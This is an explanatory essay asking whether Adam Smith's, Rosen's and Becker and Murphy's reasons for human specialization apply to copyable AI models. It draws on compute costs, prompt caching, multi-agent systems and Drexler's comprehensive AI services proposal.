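# Why Human Workers Specialize, and Whether the Same Reasons Apply to AI That Can Be Copied

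## Specialization, copyable AI and the AI services proposal

A hospital employs both surgeons and accountants, and it cannot quickly turn one into the other. In the United States, a surgeon usually completes a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school, and three to nine years of internship and residency, according to the *Physicians and Surgeons* entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook. Accountants also start with a bachelor's degree, but those who want a license as certified public accountants need 150 semester hours of college, 30 more than the usual four-year degree, according to the handbook's *Accountants and Auditors* entry. None of this training passes to the next person the hospital hires, so a second surgeon has to complete the same training as the first.

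A trained AI model does not have this limitation. Once a developer has paid for the training, it can run one copy of the model or a thousand, and every copy has all the skills that the training produced. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the cost of reproducing a machine's competence to that of a software download. Children, by contrast, spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics alone, because each child has to learn it separately.

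Learning takes time and effort, and people have dealt with this by splitting up the work. Division of labor means that different workers do different parts of a body of work. Specialization means that each worker does, or can do well, only a narrow part of it. The two often occur together, but ten clerks who each process a tenth of the same pile of forms have divided the labor without specializing, since all ten do the same job. The distinction matters more with copies of an AI model, because a thousand copies can split up a project without any copy being better at its part than the others would have been. So it is an open question which of the reasons that make people specialize also apply to workers that can be copied.

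### What copying does and does not make cheap

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly, has 405 billion weights, and training it took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to NVIDIA's *What's the Difference Between Deep Learning Training and Inference?*. Llama is a general model, meaning a single model trained on very broad data that can perform many kinds of task. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. Copies are fungible when they start, meaning that it makes no difference which of them does a given job.

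The developer pays for training once. Running the model costs something every time, because each token of output (a word or a piece of one) takes computing power of its own, known as inference compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a sense of the scale: developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while one running instance needs only a few dozen. The analysis treats the output of an AI workforce as a function of training compute T and inference compute I, and starts from the assumption that

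f(T, I) = g(T) · I

Once a model is trained, then, doubling the inference compute doubles the number of copies that can run, which doubles the output. Epoch AI also assumes that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other at a steady rate, so that a model with a tenth of the training compute does equally well with 10^c times the inference compute. Under these assumptions, output is proportional to I · T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is around 1 but quite uncertain. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

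Epoch AI makes clear that this is a toy model. The trade-off holds over a few orders of magnitude at most, and strictly linear scaling leaves out whatever the copies lose in coordinating their work. But the formula does assign the costs correctly, because an improvement in T reaches every copy at once, whereas the operator has to buy I separately for each copy.

Running a busy model soon takes as much computation as training it did. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses the rule of thumb that a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. For Llama 3.1 that makes about 810 billion operations per token, so its training run took as much arithmetic as generating some 47 trillion tokens. The same analysis puts the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the autumn of 2025, at around 19 trillion tokens a day. A model used on that scale would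 match Llama's training run in two or three days, though the comparison is rough because these are different models and arithmetic is only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and all of its research and development, of which final training runs are only a part.

Chips therefore limit how many copies can work at once. Epoch AI tried to express this limit for GPT-5 as a number of human workers. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they get through about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would equal that of about 80 million people. A second estimate, based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a human a known time, was lower, at 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from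 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do. Developers can often get better results by letting a model work longer on a request, but the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that each copy then needs more compute, so fewer can run at once. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many.

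*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on economic institutions for AI agents, takes as its test case a setting where skills can be copied exactly and cheaply but the compute to run them stays scarce. Because compute is scarce, comparative advantage may still matter among machines. The worker with a comparative advantage in a task is the one who gives up the least other output to do it.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is a large-scale example. In September 2026 the company used many copies of one unreleased model to prove that, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unbounded speeds in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and the effort took about 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens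 and 2.7 million messages. When a further trained version of the model became available during the work, OpenAI moved its agents over to it, which a hospital cannot do with its surgeons.

Running the agents was still expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI spent on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a released OpenAI model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or around $650 for each of the 10,000 agents. This is only a rough estimate, because the real cost of running the unreleased model is unknown. But each copy did add to the cost, because it needed several days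 of computing even though it needed no training of its own.

Copying a model's weights also leaves out all the information specific to its job. A model can take in only a limited amount of input at once, called its context window, and a new copy starts with only what someone puts in that window. A patient's history, a hospital's accounting rules and the reasons for last week's decision all have to be supplied this way, and every copy uses compute to read them. As this material builds up, copies stop being interchangeable. For example, anyone who replaces an agent fifty hours into a proof also has to replace whatever it has read and tried.

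A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so lessons from a job outlast it only if someone stores them or trains on them. Drexler described the standard route, in which developers gather experience from many instances, train an upgraded version centrally, test it and release it. In continual learning, by contrast, a model would lastingly acquire knowledge or skill from its own work after deployment. Dividing work among several workers also has a coordination cost, meaning the time, computing power and errors that come from fitting their work together. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged roughly three messages each per hour, and every message used tokens to write and to read.

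### The levels at which an AI system can specialize

Suppose the hospital uses one general model both to help plan operations and to keep the books. It could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or tasks, to produce a surgical model and an accounting model. This is called weight-level specialization because the two models have different weights. Training two models separately from the start would also produce it. The hospital could instead use context-level specialization, in which copies with the same weights get different instructions, documents, tools or history. For example, one copy could get the patient's file and the surgical guidelines, and another the ledger and the tax rules.

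Tools and permissions are part of a copy's context in this broad sense, but they determine what the copy can access and have little to do with its skill. The planning copy can open scans but not make payments, and the bookkeeping copy has the reverse permissions. Either could do the other's job if the hospital swapped their access and their documents.

These levels are easy to see in *Avalon-M1*, where Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. One agent, the CEO, reads the task, plans an organization and hires up to eight specialists, with roles such as "Quantitative Analyst" or "Data Engineer". The CEO is an orchestrator, a model that assigns parts of a task to other models or copies and combines the results. All the agents run on the same weights θ, but each has its own context c_t. In the paper's notation, each follows a policy π(a_t | θ,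 c_t), which gives the probability of an action a at time t given the weights and the context. The quantitative analyst differs from the data engineer only in the role description it received and in what it has read and done since.

The CEO also decides which tools each agent gets and can change them during the task. But every agent can read any teammate's full record of work, so differences in context come from what each agent reads.

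Other developers have let the weights diverge. As Zarov and colleagues describe it, the training method for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, updates only the orchestrator and freezes the agents under it. The Navier–Stokes effort varied both context and weights. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, so these groups differed only in context. It then used GPT-6 Astra, a model with different weights, for the final step of turning the finished proof into a form that a computer can check. Astra is also a general model, though, so a model can have different weights without being narrow.

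Whether AI will specialize depends on the level, because the expense and motives differ. A fine-tuned model needs its own training and testing, and it spreads that expense over fewer jobs than a general model does. It can also go out of date. OpenAI could switch its agents to a better version in the middle of a project partly because they shared one model. A developer with a hundred fine-tuned variants would probably have had to tune and test each one again. Weight-level specialization therefore has to bring enough benefit to justify this extra work. Context-level specialization requires little more than the reading and ends when the job ends. Some of it is almost unavoidable, since no copy can read everything.

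Permissions may divide work for reasons unrelated to productivity. The hospital may keep a copy away from the payment system to limit the damage from a mistake, even if that copy is the best bookkeeper available. Rules can also divide workers without changing how the work is done. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* simulates the same copied competence doing the same task under several institutions. Under a conventional market, the copy enters as a new supplier that is responsible for the task and collects the payment. Under another set of rules, a lineage of copies shares one duty. The technical steps are identical in both. An economy could therefore run on one set of weights and still have finely divided jobs, documents and responsibilities.

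### Comprehensive AI services

In Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from many coordinated services that each focus on a task. One service translates, another designs aircraft, another looks for faults in the designs, and some develop new services when needed. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI instead pictured an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Together, the services can in principle do everything that people have wanted from an AGI, but no single service has to cover the full range of tasks, and the whole need not behave as one agent. A service can still have wide knowledge. Drexler's example is a translation system that uses its knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering only to translate.

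Drexler presents CAIS both as a description of where AI development is heading and as advice to keep it on that path. He argues that developers will adopt a safety strategy more readily if it fits the direction their work is already taking. That argument depends heavily on the description being right. Policy only has to protect an existing pattern if developers have their own commercial reasons to build narrow systems. But if copies of one general model do the same work more cheaply, somebody has to pay for narrow systems or require them, and a developer who ignores the requirement gains an advantage.

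It matters here too whether the models themselves are specialized or only their assignments. Drexler defines services by what they do and leaves open how developers implement them, so a single general model with many narrow assignments could count as many services. But the proposal also relies on diverse, independent systems to check one another, and it is doubtful that giving the same weights different instructions makes them independent.

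Whether narrow systems arise by themselves depends on whether the pressures that produce narrow human workers also act on copies. Several such pressures are familiar from human work:

- Learning cost: a skill takes time to acquire, so it pays to acquire few skills and use each of them often. Economists have formal models of this.
- Switching cost: a worker who moves from one task to another loses time and concentration on the way.
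- Limited attention: a person can keep only so much in mind at once, and a narrower job leaves less to overlook.
- Local knowledge: people pick up the particulars of a client, a machine or a place by working there, and have trouble passing them on.
- Measurability: an employer can reward some kinds of work by results and not others, and a worker who has both in one job may neglect whatever the employer cannot measure.
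- Managerial control: a worker who knows only one step of a process is easier to supervise and to replace.

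## Adam Smith's three gains from the division of labor

In the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith gave three reasons to divide work: workers have less to learn, lose less time switching between tasks, and tend to invent machines for the one operation they concentrate on. Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor* reproduces the chapter with an editor's notes. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) uses Smith's pin factory in its economic case for specialized AI systems. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) uses Smith's argument to predict that growing demand for AI will bring more specialized models rather than a continued focus on general-purpose ones. Whether that follows depends on where Smith's gains come from, which his two famous examples are surprisingly bad at showing.

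### Pins and nails

Smith described a small pin workshop where ten men shared about eighteen operations, such as drawing the wire, cutting it, pointing it and fixing the head. Together they made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that a man working alone could not have made twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not one. By his estimate, dividing the work multiplied output per worker by at least 240.

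The lone worker in Smith's comparison has never learned to make pins. Peaucelle (2012), in *Rhetoric and Logic in Smith's Description of the Division of Labor*, objects that Smith changed both training and specialization at once, since an apprentice makes very little whether or not he later specializes. A fair comparison needs a trained pin maker who does every step himself. Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011), in *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, found something close to this in the French guild examination, where a candidate had to make a thousand pins. They guess that this took half a day, a rate of 2,000 pins a day, which would reduce the gain from dividing the work from 240 times to 2.4 times. This figure is very rough, because a candidate would have worked slowly to get the quality right and had simpler tools than the workshops did.

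The gain may have been smaller still. In 1794 the Norman town of Bourth had 500 pin makers in 70 workshops, some with six workers or fewer and others with up to twenty. The big workshops could divide the work more finely, but Peaucelle and Guthrie conclude that workers produced and earned the same in all of them. Some French workshops also tried to split the slowest step, fixing the head, by having a child thread the head onto the wire and a woman hammer it down. This was useless, because the women could already thread with the left hand while they hammered with the right hand and a foot.

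Smith's nail-making example comes closer to isolating the effect of practice, since each worker makes whole nails, from blowing the bellows to forging the head. A blacksmith who had never made nails could produce 200 to 300 bad ones in a day. One who was used to making them but mainly did other work could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Using the midpoint of each range, some experience multiplies output by about 3.6. Making only nails, the only step that measures specialization, multiplies it by a further 2.6.

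Even this step is uncertain, because Smith didn't say whether the smiths and the boys used the same tools or made the same nails. Peaucelle notes that Diderot's *Encyclopédie* lists ten nail-making tools and about thirty kinds of nail. The boys may also have been unusually quick. Peaucelle suspects that Smith made up the two slower smiths, and according to Econlib's editor, Smith had given a different figure for the first one, 300 or 400 nails, in his earlier lectures. So the examples support a large gain from learning a trade and a smaller, uncertain gain from doing only that trade.

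### Dexterity

Smith's first gain is dexterity. When the division of labor reduces a worker's job to one simple operation that he does all his life, he gets very fast at it. Dugald Stewart, who lectured on political economy a generation later, doubted that this speed took a lifetime to acquire. In a passage Peaucelle quotes, Stewart argues that a man who draws wire soon reaches the top speed of the human hand and would not lose it by swapping jobs with the pin cutter for a day or two.

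Ford's car factory also made a real gain from specialization that leveled off. In 1913, a team of six unspecialized workers moving along a row of cars needed 5.6 hours of labor per car. With 140 specialized workers at fixed posts, the figure fell to 3 hours, and with 177 on a longer line it fell only to 2.85. Ford got the best result, 1.55 hours, in 1914 from three identical lines with 78 workers each. Peaucelle assumes the machinery stayed the same throughout, which may be too generous, but in this case labor per car fell much more when Ford duplicated a shorter line than when it divided the work on a long one more finely.

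In AI, training takes the place of practice. Every boy in Smith's example had to make thousands of nails before he was fast, and economists' formal models of specialization start from the assumption that each worker has to learn separately. An AI developer only has to train one model to do a task well and can then copy it.

Copies also don't become more skilled by sticking to one job, since their weights usually stay fixed while they work. A copy that has kept a hospital's books all week may know more about the accounts than one that started this morning, but it is no better at accounting.

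Training still costs money, and compute a developer spends on one skill can't be spent on another. But this limit comes from the developer's budget, whereas Smith's workers were limited by the hours in their own lives. It is a reason to build narrow models only if narrow training produces a better or cheaper result than broad training, and Smith's examples of pin making and nail making don't show whether it does.

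### Time lost between tasks

The second gain is the time a worker saves by not switching tasks. Smith's example is a country weaver who also farms and has to walk between his loom and his field. Smith thought that even in a single workshop, a man "saunters a little" when he turns to something new, and that one who changes his work every half hour becomes lazy. Peaucelle replies that real weavers did not go back and forth all day, since they wove in winter and farmed in summer. The economist Stephen Marglin objected that a worker can avoid most of the loss by staying at each task longer before switching.

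Psychologists have since measured a version of this loss. In the experiments that *Task switching* (2003) reviews, people alternate between simple tasks, and right after a change they respond substantially more slowly and usually make more mistakes. Time to prepare reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. Part of the effect seems to occur because the previous task stays active in the mind for a while. Whitson, Karayanidis and colleagues (2014) report in *Reactive control processes contributing to residual switch cost and mixing cost* that some of it remains even after extensive practice. These experiments measure single responses in a laboratory, so they are little help in estimating how long a weaver needs to settle down at his loom, but they do suggest that switching tasks impairs performance.

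A new copy has nothing left over from a previous task, so the only work involved in switching is reading. Before a copy can work on the hospital's accounts, it has to process its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the accounting rules. For each token, it computes intermediate results that it refers back to as it writes. Providers can store these results, which is called prompt caching. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model continues from the stored results and only has to process what is new.

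*Silent and Costly* (2026), a paper on how agents fail to use this feature properly, puts the price of stored input at about a tenth of the normal price. The newest models are cheaper than that. Anthropic charges a fortieth of the normal price for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Price per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
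| Input without caching | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Input written to the cache | $10.00 (kept for 5 minutes) | $10.00 (kept for 30 minutes) |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output | $40.00 | $40.00 |

Suppose the hospital's accounting rules and its surgical guidelines each take up 100,000 tokens. With Fable 5.2, reading either document without caching costs 80 cents. Writing it to the cache costs a dollar and each later reading costs 2 cents, so caching pays off by the second use. Each use also restarts the five-minute cache lifetime. If both kinds of request keep coming in, both documents stay in the cache, and reading the accounting rules costs 2 cents whether the previous request was about surgery or accounting. Switching between the two adds no cost, because every request has to supply its whole context anyway.

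The cost returns when a context is rarely used. If the hospital has one accounting question every two hours, the stored results expire between questions and it pays the full 80 cents each time. The cost also returns when the context varies. For example, a date near the top of the prompt that changes with every request prevents reuse of anything after it. An operator therefore has some reason to use a few standard roles and to send similar requests close together. This is a mild form of context-level specialization, but no particular copy has to stay in a role, because requests from the same customer workspace can share the cache.

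In practice, caching saves less than the prices suggest, because new input and all output still cost full price. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in more than 500 sessions. In each session, agents started with 10,000 tokens of instructions and searched the web to answer research questions. Caching cut the total cost by 41 to 80% and the wait for the first token by 13 to 31%.

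Operators can also save by handling work in batches. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* offers half price for large volumes of requests that do not need an immediate answer. OpenAI takes 30% off for requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% for eight. These discounts depend on waiting, not on subject. Chips can run many requests through one set of weights together, so a question about surgery can share a batch with one about payroll if both go to the same model. Two fine-tuned models would usually need separate batches, or at least extra work to combine them, so batching favors the general model.

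*Reasoning about pin-making, the Adam Smith's example on the division of labour*, an article by Peaucelle, traces part of pin makers' high output to working on several pins at once. According to Peaucelle and Guthrie, a French draft from 1700 describes workers cutting 500 pieces of wire with each cut. To get that benefit, a worker had to cut a lot of wire before moving on to the next step, but he did not have to be a wire cutter for life.

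### Invention

Smith's third gain is the invention of machines. He argued that people are more likely to find a better method when "the whole attention of their minds" goes to a single object. He told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that he could go and play. Econlib's editor calls the story largely mythical. It seems to come from a misreading of a 1744 account, in which a float already worked the valve. In that account, a boy named Humphry Potter did improve the engine he attended, raising its speed from at most ten strokes a minute to fifteen or sixteen.

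In the next paragraph, Smith credited some improvements instead to "philosophers", whose trade is to observe everything and do nothing, and who can therefore combine "the most distant and dissimilar objects". In his lectures he credited them with the water wheel and the steam engine. He thought a philosopher differed from a street porter mainly by habit and education. The editor quotes an opposing view from Bernard Mandeville, who had written decades earlier that people who inquire into the reasons of things are mostly idle, and that useful improvements come from those who "put their hand to the plough".

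So Smith argued that improvements come both from workers who focus on one operation and from observers with broad knowledge. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whom Peaucelle quotes, reconciled the two arguments by saying that the source depends on the state of technology. When methods are simple, a worker who looks at one operation all day will find small improvements to it. As methods get more complex, solutions draw on several fields, and the specialized worker no longer knows enough to find them.

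The philosopher's advantage clearly favors a general model, which has learned from many fields and can combine them in one answer. The workman's advantage doesn't count much against such a model, because the workman needs undivided attention, and a copy can give a job its full attention without having narrow weights. Specializing this way takes up only some of the copy's context window, whereas a person has to give up years of learning about other fields. The opposing groups of agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort each had a single goal but could still draw on everything the model had learned. Anthropic reports a similar combination in *Claude Fable 5.2*, where it says the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents and come up with new analytical methods for difficult physics computations.

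Some evidence suggests that narrow assignments help AI agents improve. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market of agents in which a program rewrites each agent's instructions after feedback. Agents with a narrow role kept making the same kinds of mistake, so the program could correct them with a few concrete rules. A generalist agent had too many different subtasks, and each rewrite mostly added more general caution, which made its instructions longer without making it more competitive. This is one case study in one artificial market, and the specialization was in the instructions. But it is close to what Smith had in mind, and it gives operators a reason to keep roles narrow even when all the agents could do everything.

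When one copy discovers something, the others can learn it almost immediately. If a copy finds a better way to check invoices and writes it down in 1,000 tokens, a thousand other copies can read the note for about $8 in total at Fable 5.2's normal price, or 20 cents from the cache. The copy can also write a program that does the check. Somebody has to test the method first, since a bad one spreads just as easily. But the copies that use the improvement don't need to have specialized in invoices, and the copy that found it doesn't have to keep working on them.

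Stewart had noticed a related weakness in Smith's argument. He wrote that once a machine has been invented, it replaces the divided labor altogether, so the division of labor cannot be credited with what the machine does afterwards. In pin making, for example, the American engineer Lemuel Wright patented a machine in 1824 that combined several of the steps, and after later improvements one worker could watch over eight operations at once.

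### What is left of the three gains

Copying removes most of the gain from dexterity, because copies don't need practice and don't get better by repeating a task. The gain from avoiding switching shrinks to the compute saved by not reading another context, which is small for contexts in frequent use. The gain from invention shrinks least. Working on one problem for a long time is still worthwhile, but a copy of a general model can be assigned only that problem until it is solved.

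This weakens the prediction in *Beyond Monoliths*. Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labor, and a larger market for AI probably will support more distinct roles, with their own instructions and tools. Developers could also afford to train a larger number of narrow models, since each would have more users to share its training cost. But growth also spreads the cost of a general model over more uses, so market size alone doesn't determine which kind developers will build.

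## The cost of learning a skill once and using it many times

Smith compared a worker's skill to a machine, because it costs money to acquire and has to earn that money back. A machine that stands idle most of the week is a poor investment, and so is a skill that its owner rarely uses. The labor economist Sherwin Rosen used this point to explain specialization. In *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983), he argued that learning a skill costs the same however much a person uses it afterwards, so the return on learning rises with use. People therefore do best to learn a few skills and use them as much as they can.

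Rosen's explanation for specialization, that a skill learned once can be used many times, holds even if everyone starts out with the same talents. *Specialized Careers* (2014), an article on how firms assign work, lists it separately from comparative advantage. McLaughlin's survey of Rosen's work, *Sherwin Rosen* (2020), describes a related theme in that work, that much inequality comes from the actions of identical people. Copies of one model also start out identical, so Rosen's argument would apply to them too if they had to learn separately.

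Suppose a business needs ten skills, each skill takes 1,000 hours to learn, and a career lasts 20,000 hours. A generalist who learns all ten spends half the career learning and has 10,000 hours left for work. A specialist who learns only one has 19,000 hours left, or 95% of the career. That is 19 hours of work for each hour of learning, compared with one for the generalist.

Now suppose that one model learns all ten skills in 10,000 hours, and a million copies of it then work for 20,000 hours each. The learning time comes to 36 seconds per copy. Teaching the model only one skill would reduce this to 3.6 seconds, a difference too small to justify leaving out the other nine. Even with only ten copies, the total learning time is 10,000 hours, the same as for ten human specialists who each learn one skill. The copies have as much time left for work as the specialists do, and each copy can do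 every part of the work.

Real training runs take the equivalent of far more than 10,000 hours. Training Llama 3.1 took about as much arithmetic as generating 47 trillion tokens. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought (240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day), that is about 1.6 billion hours of thinking. Divided among a million copies, it is still nearly 1,600 hours each, or 8% of a 20,000-hour career. But a developer who wants all the skills can't reduce the total by dividing them among several models. In the example, ten models with one skill each need 10,000 hours of learning in total, the same as one model with ten skills.

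### Becker and Murphy's model

The example leaves out the difficulty of coordinating ten specialists. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) includes it in a model that determines the best degree of specialization. In this model, the workers start out identical. A product requires a very large number of tasks, all of them necessary, as a pin needs both a point and a head. Total output is therefore only as large as output on the task with the lowest output.

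A worker's hourly productivity at one task is

E = d · H^γ · T_h^θ

where T_h is the time the worker has spent learning that task and H is the general knowledge available, such as science and schooling. The constants d, γ and θ are positive. The most important is θ, which measures how much learning helps. If θ is 0.5, four times as much learning doubles hourly productivity.

Output on the task is E · T_w, where T_w is the time spent working on it. A worker who has a total time T for the task has to divide it between learning and working, so T_h + T_w = T. More learning makes each working hour more productive but leaves fewer of them. The product T_h^θ · (T − T_h) is largest when the worker spends a share θ/(1 + θ) of the time on learning, which is a third if θ is 0.5. Putting this back into the formula gives

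output on the task = A · H^γ · T^(1+θ)

where A = d · θ^θ / (1 + θ)^(1+θ) is a constant. Because the exponent is greater than 1, output rises faster than the time spent. With θ at 0.5, a worker who doubles the time for a task gets about 2.8 times the output.

Now let n workers divide the tasks equally. Each has one unit of time and a fraction 1/n of the tasks, and so has n times as much time for each task as somebody who does them all. Output on every task, and therefore of the whole product, is A · H^γ · n^(1+θ). Dividing by the n members gives the benefit per member:

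B = A · H^γ · n^θ

A specialist in a team of 25 and a lone worker both spend a third of their time learning, but the specialist has only a twenty-fifth of the tasks to learn. The specialist therefore spends 25 times as long learning each task, which makes each working hour five times as productive if θ is 0.5.

Becker and Murphy subtract a coordination cost per member, C(n), without which the best team would include everybody in the market. They argue that this cost grows with the size of the team because people have more incentive to shirk when they receive a smaller share of the output, members whose part is indispensable can hold out for more, and misunderstandings become more likely as the number of specialists rises. Net output per member is B − C, and the best team size, n*, is where one more member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

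As a made-up example, let θ = 0.5, A · H^γ = 1 and C(n) = 0.1(n − 1). Net output per member is then √n − 0.1(n − 1). The benefit grows at a rate of 0.5/√n and the cost at a rate of 0.1. These rates are equal when √n = 5, so n* = 25.

| Team size | Benefit per member | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
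| 25 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Specialization makes each member of the best team 2.6 times as productive as a person working alone. A team of a hundred would have the most skilled members in the table but would lose nearly all its output to coordination.

### The size of the market and the cost of coordination

In Becker and Murphy's model, the size of the market limits specialization, as Smith said it did, only when the market has fewer than n* workers. A town with ten pin makers would put them all in one team, and each would produce about 2.3 in the example. A city with a thousand pin makers would form forty teams of 25, and another thousand would add more teams without making anyone more specialized.

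Becker and Murphy think that something other than market size limits how far most modern workers specialize. Any large city has many pediatricians, copy editors and translators who offer practically the same skills. If market size were the only limit, they would have divided their fields further. A pediatrician who treated only one disease would learn more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such pediatricians. Doctors do specialize in childhood cancer and liver disease, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

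The same argument implies that England's pin factories, Smith's own example, could have specialized further by merging. Becker and Murphy suggest that they didn't merge because it would have cost more than it gained. The Norman pin workshops at Bourth fit this explanation fairly well, since workers in the bigger ones produced no more than those in the smaller ones. Becker and Murphy admit that many examples can support either view. Cities, for instance, may have more specialists than small towns because their markets are larger, or because specialists who live close together can coordinate more easily.

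*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how AI changes the boundaries of jobs, describes a similar trade-off for firms. Giving two tasks to one worker saves a hand-off but creates "idle skill", because the firm needs somebody who can do both tasks and uses only one skill at a time. In the paper's three-task example, three separate jobs are cheapest if hand-offs cost nothing, but combining tasks may be cheaper if hand-offs have a cost.

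Several economists expect AI to reduce coordination costs. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) uses the example of medicine, where one doctor used to handle a patient's care but several specialists now have to share information, and suggests that AI agents could reduce the friction between them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could cut coordination costs dramatically, so that firms could hold a wider range of capabilities. If these costs fall, Becker and Murphy's model predicts more specialization among human workers. If the coordination cost in the example fell by half, to 0.05(n − 1), the best team would grow from 25 to 100 and net output per member from 2.6 to about 5. So AI assistants might well make human jobs narrower. The prediction is different for the AI itself, because lower coordination costs lead to more specialization only if there is a gain from specializing.

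### The same model with copies

Becker and Murphy wrote about people who learn separately, and the following extension to copies is not theirs. Suppose all the workers are copies of one model and share everything it has learned. Learning then takes none of each worker's own time. The model receives a fixed amount of training, L, for each task, and every copy benefits from it. A copy's hourly productivity is d · H^γ · L^θ at every task, whether it does one task or all of them.

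A copy that works alone has one unit of time for each task and produces d · H^γ · L^θ. In a team of n, each copy has n units of time for each of its tasks, so the team makes n times as much. Divided among n members, that is the same amount per copy as before. Net output per copy is

d · H^γ · L^θ − C(n)

and team size now appears only in the cost. Becker and Murphy mention this case in passing: if the benefit did not depend on n, one-member teams would be efficient as long as the coordination cost rises with n. For people this was a hypothetical, but for copies it follows from sharing the training. With the cost function from the example, 25 copies that divided the tasks among themselves would each lose 2.4 units of output to coordination and gain nothing. If coordination were free, every team size would do equally well, and there would still be no gain from specializing.

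A one-member team here means one copy makes the whole product. A thousand copies can still work side by side, each doing a complete job for a different customer. The model also leaves out deadlines. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort added up to roughly a hundred years of work for a single copy, so the agents had to divide it to save time. But saving time is no reason for any agent to have narrower skills than the others.

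Somebody still has to pay for L. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for M copies and can use any part of it for training instead, at a fixed rate of exchange. Spending L on training leaves M − L for work, and the developer wants to make L^θ · (M − L) as large as possible. This is the same problem that the individual worker had, with the same answer: a share θ/(1 + θ) should go to learning. Output per unit of computing power is then

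A · H^γ · M^θ

which is Becker and Murphy's benefit per member with M in place of n. In other words, M copies of a general model get as much out of learning as a team of M human specialists would, and they don't have to form a team to get it. With M = 25 and the other numbers as before, each unit of computing power yields 5, compared with 2.6 for the best human team. The formula can't hold for ever larger M, since no skill improves without limit, but it doesn't need to hold very far to make the difference large.

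The model has the same form as Epoch AI's, in which output is proportional to I · T^c and c corresponds to θ. If c is 1, the best share for training is one half, which happens to be close to Epoch AI's estimate of the share that OpenAI spent on all its research and development in 2025. Learning can therefore remain a large part of the total cost of AI. A developer that runs more copies has reason to train its AI further, so the cost of training grows with the number of copies it is spread across.

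A larger market can make human workers more specialized, as far as coordination allows, whereas for an AI that can be copied, it makes it worthwhile to train the model better at everything its users need. Rosen studied something similar in entertainment, where one recording can serve millions of listeners. In the simplest version of his model, as McLaughlin describes it, reaching a larger audience costs nothing and the most talented performer supplies the entire market. The case of an AI model is less extreme because each additional user requires more inference compute, but one model's skill can still serve them all.

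However, this sharing usually happens only within one company. Two developers that each train a model for all tasks duplicate the same learning. If each covered only half of the tasks with the same budget, it could give each task twice the training, which would raise productivity by about 41% when θ is 0.5. So the old argument for specialization still applies to developers, though no longer to copies. Developers could get the same gain by merging or by all using one company's model.

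*The Wealth of Agents* (2026) models developers who compete with limited budgets and finds that they become generalists, assuming that each further gain in a capability costs more than the last. Under that assumption, a developer eventually benefits more from improving a different skill. If each gain costs the same, developers may specialize instead. The analysis also leaves out the cost of splitting a request among different developers' agents and combining their answers, which can use up the gain from using specialists.

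### The burden of knowledge

Becker and Murphy cite growing knowledge as one of the main reasons people have become more specialized. In their model, knowledge (H) makes time spent learning more productive, and specialists benefit most because they spend that time on fewer tasks. If A · H^γ doubled in the example, the best team would grow from 25 members to 100. They note that probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, while over 75% of American physicians were by the time they wrote. Engineers also became more specialized. Britain's civil engineers had an institution from 1818, and mechanical engineers started their own in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906.

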